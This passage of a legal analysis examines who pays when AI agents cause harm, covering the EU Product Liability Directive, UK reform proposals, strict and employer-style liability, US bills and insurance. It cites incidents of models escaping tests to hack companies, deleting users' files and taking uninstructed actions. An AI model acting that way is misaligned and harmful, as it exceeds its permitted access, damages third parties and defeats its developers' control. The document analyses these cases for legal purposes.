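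The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The malfunction presumption is close to the stronger form of Ramakrishnan's proposal, but it presumes a defect rather than carelessness. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A model emptying a folder may be a less obvious one, because the developer could say that the user had asked for a thorough clear-out.

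The last presumption was written partly with AI in mind. A claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works, or even prove that explaining it would be excessively difficult. But the presumption may help less than an American reader would expect, because European courts often require a high degree of probability before they accept a fact, and the presumption may only lower that requirement to roughly the American standard. If a judge thinks a defect is 60% likely, a Californian claimant would win on that point without any presumption. A claimant in a stricter country would lose without the presumption and probably win with it, although the Directive doesn't define "likely".

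### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The court looks at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not at what the manufacturer knew. The expense of discovering the defect presumably doesn't matter, which makes the defence narrower than an argument based on Hand's formula.

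Nobody can predict every act of an AI model, but the defence concerns the defect behind those acts, and developers have for years documented their models' tendency to overstep instructions. The defence is more promising for a kind of failure that no researcher has yet seen. Even then, it may not last, because the relevant period can run for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. The developer will probably lose the defence if it keeps selling access to the same model after researchers publish a way to detect the problem.

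Member states can depart from this part of the Directive. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

### Whose losses count?

The Directive compensates only damage suffered by individuals, who don't have to be customers. An insurer or representative can bring their claims. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and data leaks are not enough by themselves. The Directive also excludes property used only for work and any data used even partly for work.

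Manufacturers can't limit their liability by contract. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the new law removes the old €500 deductible for property damage, which matters because many claims over lost files will be small.

The product must also have reached the EU market or been "put into service" there, meaning it was first used commercially in the EU before anyone had put it on the market. A manufacturer that disputes this has to prove that neither happened.

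### A consumer whose agent deletes her files

Suppose a retired teacher in Croatia subscribes in January 2027 to a newly released agent. She asks it to sort her photographs by year, and it deletes twenty years of family pictures. She has a good claim because the agent is a product, the pictures had nothing to do with work, and emptying a folder instead of sorting it looks like an obvious malfunction. If the developer disputes the claim, she can ask for the logs.

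Even if her claim is easy to prove, she may receive very little. If she can restore the pictures from a free backup, she may have no material loss. If she pays a specialist €900 to recover them, she can claim the €900. If they are permanently lost, their sentimental value is a non-material loss, and the Directive leaves national law to decide whether to compensate it.

The wedding photographer would probably get nothing for the lost archive, despite being an individual rather than a company, because the data was used for work. If the agent had wrecked a laptop that the photographer used for both work and family, the law would cover the laptop. EU lawmakers excluded data used even partly for work because they feared too many lawsuits. Their worry is understandable, but the exclusion denies compensation to many self-employed people who have no IT department to restore their files.

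### A company hacked during an internal test

Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a test, breaks into a European software company and copies its code. The company spends €300,000 on staff time and consultants. It can't claim under the Directive because only human beings can. A person with the same losses couldn't claim either, because the losses are purely financial and the data was professional and still intact. A claim by Hugging Face would fail for the same reasons.

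If the escaped model had deleted the teacher's photographs instead, she could claim for the damage, but the developer would reply that it had never released the model. If the test ran in California, that would probably defeat her claim, because nobody had put the model on the market or into service in the EU.

If the test ran in a data centre in Finland, she could argue that the test was the model's first commercial use in the EU. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer helps her a little, because it includes a company that makes a product for its own use. But the recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products put into service, and a company normally tests a lift before putting it into service. The developer would probably win if it had only been testing the model, but its position would be weaker if its staff were also using the model for their ordinary work.

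### Which countries have adopted the rules?

In August 2026, the law firm Reed Smith reported that three member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve had draft legislation. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of these and were expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

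Some of these countries may have finished since, but others will be late. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so until a late country acts, a claimant there will have to sue under its existing law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it.

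The national versions should be nearly identical, because member states generally may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive. Reed Smith notes, however, that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption in the table. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

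The hacked company might have got more help from a second law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in September 2022. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that the proposal also covered damage to companies. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposal's two main tools as a rebuttable presumption of causality and court orders for evidence about high-risk AI systems. Claimants would still have had to show fault.

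The presumption could have helped in a case like Hugging Face's, where OpenAI can argue that stopping the test on June 27 would only have made the break-in happen sooner. The evidence orders would have been less useful. EU law applies the term "high-risk" mainly to systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, so the orders might not have covered a hacking model under test. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI.

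The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025), and it formally withdrew it that October. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed reluctance among national governments. The Parliament was also divided. Its internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and its legal affairs committee decided in December 2025 not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

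Fault-based claims therefore depend on national law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, and national laws differ considerably. French law in principle makes anyone whose fault causes damage pay for it, including purely financial damage. The main German provision protects listed interests such as health and property but doesn't cover purely financial damage. Since EU rules usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, the company's €300,000 claim would be much stronger if the company were in France than in Germany. In either country, the company would have to prove fault without the Directive's disclosure rules. A similar company suing in California would face the economic loss rule but could demand the developer's logs and messages.

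The break-ins of 2026 have revived the argument over AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI's Sam Altman has floated a similar idea. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, thinks the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, is enough. The Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under it. But Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, points out that fines may punish a company without compensating its victims.

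### The United Kingdom

Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's 1985 directive. According to The Legal 500, a guide to law firms, software can count as a product under the Act when it is part of a physical object, but the Act doesn't cover services. The Act probably wouldn't cover the teacher's online agent.

In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers the Act "no longer fit for purpose". Its proposals of October 8, 2026, published in *Product liability*, are close to the EU's new rules. They would cover software and AI however a company supplies them, compensate people for destroyed data, and create a rebuttable presumption of defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the Commission expects to make its final recommendations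 late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate.

Northern Ireland may change its law sooner. The law firm CMS reports in *Product Liability reform* that Northern Ireland will adopt the EU Directive by December 9, though The Legal 500 says only that it may do so. If it does, the teacher could have a better claim in Belfast than in London.

The UK government promised in its October budget to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) links this to growing alarm over the cost of attacks, such as the 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Because the consultation is about insecure technology, it may do more to help hacked companies sue the maker of the software an agent broke through than to help them sue the agent's developer.

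## Would liability without fault serve victims better?

Even under the EU's new law, a claimant has to show a defect unless a court presumes one. US tort law has two older rules that require no proof of carelessness or a defect. Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. An employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them well. Neither rule clearly applies to AI models now, but scholars have argued for extending both, and some members of Congress want statutes that would also move toward liability without fault.

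### Is a hacking test abnormally dangerous?

In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), an exterminator released cyanide gas in the basement of a commercial building, and the gas poisoned a man who worked in the building's pharmacy. The California Supreme Court held that the exterminator was liable no matter how careful he had been. A judge decides whether an activity is dangerous enough for this rule to apply, using six factors from the second edition of the Restatement. A claimant doesn't need all six but usually needs several.

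| Restatement factor | Applied to testing a model's hacking ability |
|---|---|
| A high risk of harm to people, land or movable property | Disputable. Anthropic's first search found about one break-in per 47,000 runs, but developers do a great many runs |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Not so far, but a break-in at a hospital could kill someone |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputable. Every sandbox may have flaws, but a disconnected one is much safer |
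| The activity is uncommon | Helps the victim, because few organisations do it |
| The place is unsuitable | Helps the victim if the test has a route to the internet |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Helps the developer, because testing can prevent worse accidents |

Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks advanced AI should qualify for strict liability and calls the Hugging Face break-in "a perfect example". He argues that the safeguards on AI models will always be imperfect, just as blasting sometimes throws debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone has been careful. Strict liability would spare judges and jurors from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. He suggests that it might make the company hosting a model and the person using it each liable for the whole loss. That seems too broad, because it could make the man in Australia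 pay for a hack when he only wanted a place in a fitness class.

OpenAI's later technical report makes the break-in look more like the result of ordinary carelessness than like a dynamite accident that happens despite reasonable care. Any evidence Hugging Face offers that a short pause or a disconnected server would have prevented the break-in weakens its argument that reasonable care could not have done so. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak and that negligence law could deal with it.

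The photographer is better placed to use the rule, because there is no sign of an earlier warning and so care plausibly would not have been enough. AISI's exercise also fits the rule fairly well, since the agents had internet access throughout and no sandbox could have kept them off it.

Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally concerned injuries and property damage, and that a court would have to stretch it to cover financial loss or stolen data. If a court refused, the photographer could still recover, as long as deleting the archive counts as property damage. Hugging Face would gain very little, because its main difficulty is the kind of loss it suffered rather than proving carelessness. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could adopt the rule, and they could then specify which financial losses it covers.

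### What if the dangerous activity is useful?

Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would apply strict liability to developing frontier models in general, which he compares to keeping a pet tiger. When a driver hits somebody, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow about AI, so a developer that followed the usual safety practices would escape liability even if it should never have trained or released the model. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider whether to train or release the model at all.

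This description of negligence is a little too narrow, since a jury could find that OpenAI should have kept its hacking tests off for longer in July. But it would be much more reluctant to find that OpenAI should never have built the research model, so Weil has identified a real gap.

One objection to comparing AI models to tigers is that AI models are far more common. Cars kill far more people than tigers do, but courts don't treat driving as abnormally dangerous, largely because almost everybody drives. Weil can answer that only a few companies develop frontier models, however many people use them. Testing an unreleased model's hacking ability is even less common, so it is a better candidate for strict liability than AI in general.

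Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. His prediction is probably right, because judges can consider a technology's value under the sixth factor and most will think AI has some. But usefulness can't be decisive, since dynamite is useful too and its use is still subject to strict liability. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

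Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives too little weight to benefits for people other than the developer. Suppose a hacking test would be worth $1 million to the developer and $10 million to hospitals and banks, because it would help them find flaws in their software. Even in a good sandbox, the test carries an expected $2 million of harm to strangers. Under negligence law, a careful developer would run the test, because it would not have to pay for the harm. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $1 million on the test and might cancel it, although the test would do $9 million more good than harm.

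Weil argues that if AI's benefits outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on. This argument holds for benefits that customers pay for, but the hospitals and banks in this example pay nothing. Weil partly accepts this objection, since he expects companies to underinvest in safety research even if they must pay for the harm their models do, and he suggests prizes and subsidies to make up the shortfall.

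The worst arrangement would apply strict liability only to testing. A developer could then reduce its exposure by testing less and selling a model it understood poorly, and its victims would have to prove carelessness or a defect. Weil's proposal avoids this by covering both training and deployment, which would give the developer a strong reason to find problems before release. The developer would also have less to fear from recording those problems, since evidence of fault would make little difference if it had to pay anyway.

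But strict liability for all harm involving a model would go too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack from it and steals from someone's crypto wallet. It seems wrong to make the developer pay for the theft just because its model taught programming well. This objection is much weaker when no human chose the crime, so a legislature could limit strict liability to acts that nobody instructed the model to take.

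Two groups have proposed other limits on strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) treats frontier AI development as ultrahazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm, and exempts startups, university researchers and users. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has urged senators to adopt strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure. Both limits would protect most useful AI work from strict liability, but neither would much help a photographer or a company that loses four code repositories.

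### Could the developer answer for its model as an employer?

On the orthodox view, an employer's vicarious liability for its employees can't extend to a model, because a model owes nobody a duty. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, think courts could plausibly extend it to AI agents that act on behalf of their designers or users. Ramakrishnan points out that some proposals that look like negligence, including the one in Ryan Abbott's book *The Reasonable Robot*, are really vicarious liability. Under these proposals, a court would ask whether the *model* was negligent and, if it was, make a human pay even if no human had been careless.

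The court would then have to decide what counts as a careless model. Suppose a bank uses an agent to check a million lines of code in an hour, and the agent misses a flaw that a criminal later exploits. A team of engineers would have taken months and probably missed more. The agent did very well compared with the engineers, but badly compared with a better model released last week. If courts used the best available model as the standard, every other model would be careless much of the time. If they used a competent human, a developer would pay damages for the occasional absurd mistake that no person would make, even if its model made far fewer mistakes overall.

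The problem is much smaller when the agent hacks somebody. A human employee who deliberately breaks into another company has done wrong however competent he is, so the court doesn't need a standard of competence. But some of the models in Irregular's tests apparently mistook real websites for part of a simulation. To judge whether that belief was reasonable, the court would again have to decide what to compare the model with.

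An employer is also liable only for acts connected with the job. California courts ask whether the act was a typical or "broadly incidental" risk of the employer's business, which can include some odd behaviour. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some valves on the drydock holding the ship, damaging both. A federal appeals court made the government pay for the drydock, although this was not part of the sailor's duties. By that standard, breaking into an outside computer is a typical risk of testing a hacking agent.

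It is less clear what would fall outside an AI agent's job. Courts excuse employers when a worker acts for personal reasons, as when a bouncer attacks a romantic rival. An AI agent has no personal business to pursue, and everything it does results from its training, its instructions and what it encounters. If someone asked an agent to book a fitness class and it started mining cryptocurrency instead, a court might find it hard to call this a personal errand. On that reasoning, the developer could be liable for almost anything its models did.

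The law might also treat the agent as having two employers, its developer and its user. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) that it is unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they tell models to do. When one company lends a worker to another, California courts can hold both liable. Treating an agent's user the same way would be harsh on the man in Australia, who could neither supervise the agent closely nor change its training, while the developer could at least do the latter.

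| Rule | What the photographer would gain | What Hugging Face would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | A great deal, because there is little evidence of carelessness | Little, because most of its losses are financial |
| Employer-style liability | A great deal, for the same reason | Possibly more, if the agent's knowledge counted as the company's under California's hacking statute |

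The second entry for Hugging Face depends on judges attributing an agent's knowledge to a company, which they would be reluctant to do under a statute that is also a criminal law.

### What Congress is considering

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks support making developers pay for unsafe products, but argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. According to Eastland, legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, and few precedents establish who must pay for a rogue agent or how careful its developer had to be.

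| Proposal | What it would do about liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking | Introduced, not law |
| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents | Discussion draft |

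Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, whose liability provision addresses uninstructed acts more directly than anything in current law. Because the provision covers *unintended* actions, a victim wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company knew about the break-in. Its value to victims would depend on the final wording, especially on whether a careful developer could escape liability and whether the victim could claim for staff time. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so it would not help the victims of 2026.

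On September 30, the day after LASST sued OpenAI, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they argued this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill along these lines. Both that bill and the AI LEAD Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them by then.

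Criminal liability would frighten developers but might do little for victims. The owner of a dog that bites someone usually has to pay the medical bills, but prosecutors don't treat him as if he had attacked the victim himself. A prosecution can delay a claim for compensation, because employees who fear criminal charges can refuse to testify.

The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) focuses more directly on compensation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on October 7, according to her announcement on Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would help third parties, who have no contract with the developer and often no way of knowing what went wrong. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the draft is meant to make it easier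 to sue developers for damages.

### Would the developer be able to pay?

OpenAI could easily pay for the damage from the Hugging Face break-in. But no liability rule can recover more than a company and its insurers have. If an AI system killed a million people, Weil notes, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance. The prospect of liability for two million deaths would then deter the developer no more than liability for one million.

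Weil's answer is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If there were 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, each award would cover a thousandth of the catastrophe's harm, so together the awards could account for harm up to 1,000 times what a company can pay. If there were only ten, the limit would be ten times what the company can pay. The awards would also make it worthwhile to sue over a modest loss.

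Existing law makes this hard. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, so a victim with a $2 million loss could normally expect less than $20 million in punitive damages. California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. And because California doesn't let insurance cover punitive damages, a small developer that paid them might have less money left for other victims.

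Weil and colleagues suggest requiring insurance for some uses of AI, as states do for driving. Insurers could charge careful developers less, and victims would have somebody solvent to claim from. But when many businesses build on the same model, one failure could produce claims from all of them at once, and insurers prefer risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. Weil and colleagues think that AI catastrophes costing hundreds of billions of dollars may test the limits of what anyone can insure.

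Even a developer with insurance may not have insurance that covers the harm. Standard business liability policies cover damage to "tangible property" and specify that electronic data isn't tangible, so a small developer would need separate cyber or technology cover to pay for the photographer's archive. Since January 2026, insurers have also had standard wording they can use to exclude harm arising from generative AI.

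The choice of legal claim can also affect whether a victim is paid. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, insurance covers a company's negligence but not its wilful acts. If a victim proved that a small developer had deliberately sent its agent to hack, the developer's insurer could refuse to pay. The victim might have recovered more by proving only that the developer was careless.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offers another model for very large accidents. It caps the liability of nuclear plant operators but requires them to carry insurance and to contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, which together would provide about $16 billion. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because developers would have less reason to avoid harm above it. This is a good argument about safety, but a victim might prefer a guaranteed share of a fund to an unlimited claim against a bankrupt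 company. Congress could require frontier developers to contribute to a fund without capping their liability.

### Is a small loss worth suing over?

For most victims of the 2026 incidents, a lawsuit would cost more than they lost. In the US, each side usually pays its own lawyers even if it wins. Suppose the photographer lost $60,000. Proving carelessness would require experts on sandboxes and might cost $100,000 for a 40% chance of winning, so suing wouldn't make sense. If the photographer only had to prove that the developer's agent deleted the archive, the case might cost $20,000 and have an 80% chance of success, which would make it worth bringing.

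Liability without fault could help even more in small claims court, where an individual in California can seek up to $12,500 without a lawyer. These courts don't allow the lengthy discovery a claimant would need to find out who ignored an alert or approved a restart. They are better at simple questions, such as whether an agent wiped a hard drive and how much the repair cost.

A victim's own insurance may be even more useful. If Hugging Face had cyber insurance, its insurer might have paid for the forensic work within months, and could then have sued OpenAI to recover the money. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims could afford experts that no single customer could afford. But it would still face the economic loss rule, because an insurer that sues this way has only the rights its customer had.

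Under any of these rules, the victim also has to find out whose agent caused the harm. Even Hugging Face had not done so when it announced the break-in. The customer who lost a place in the fitness class might never learn that an agent was involved.
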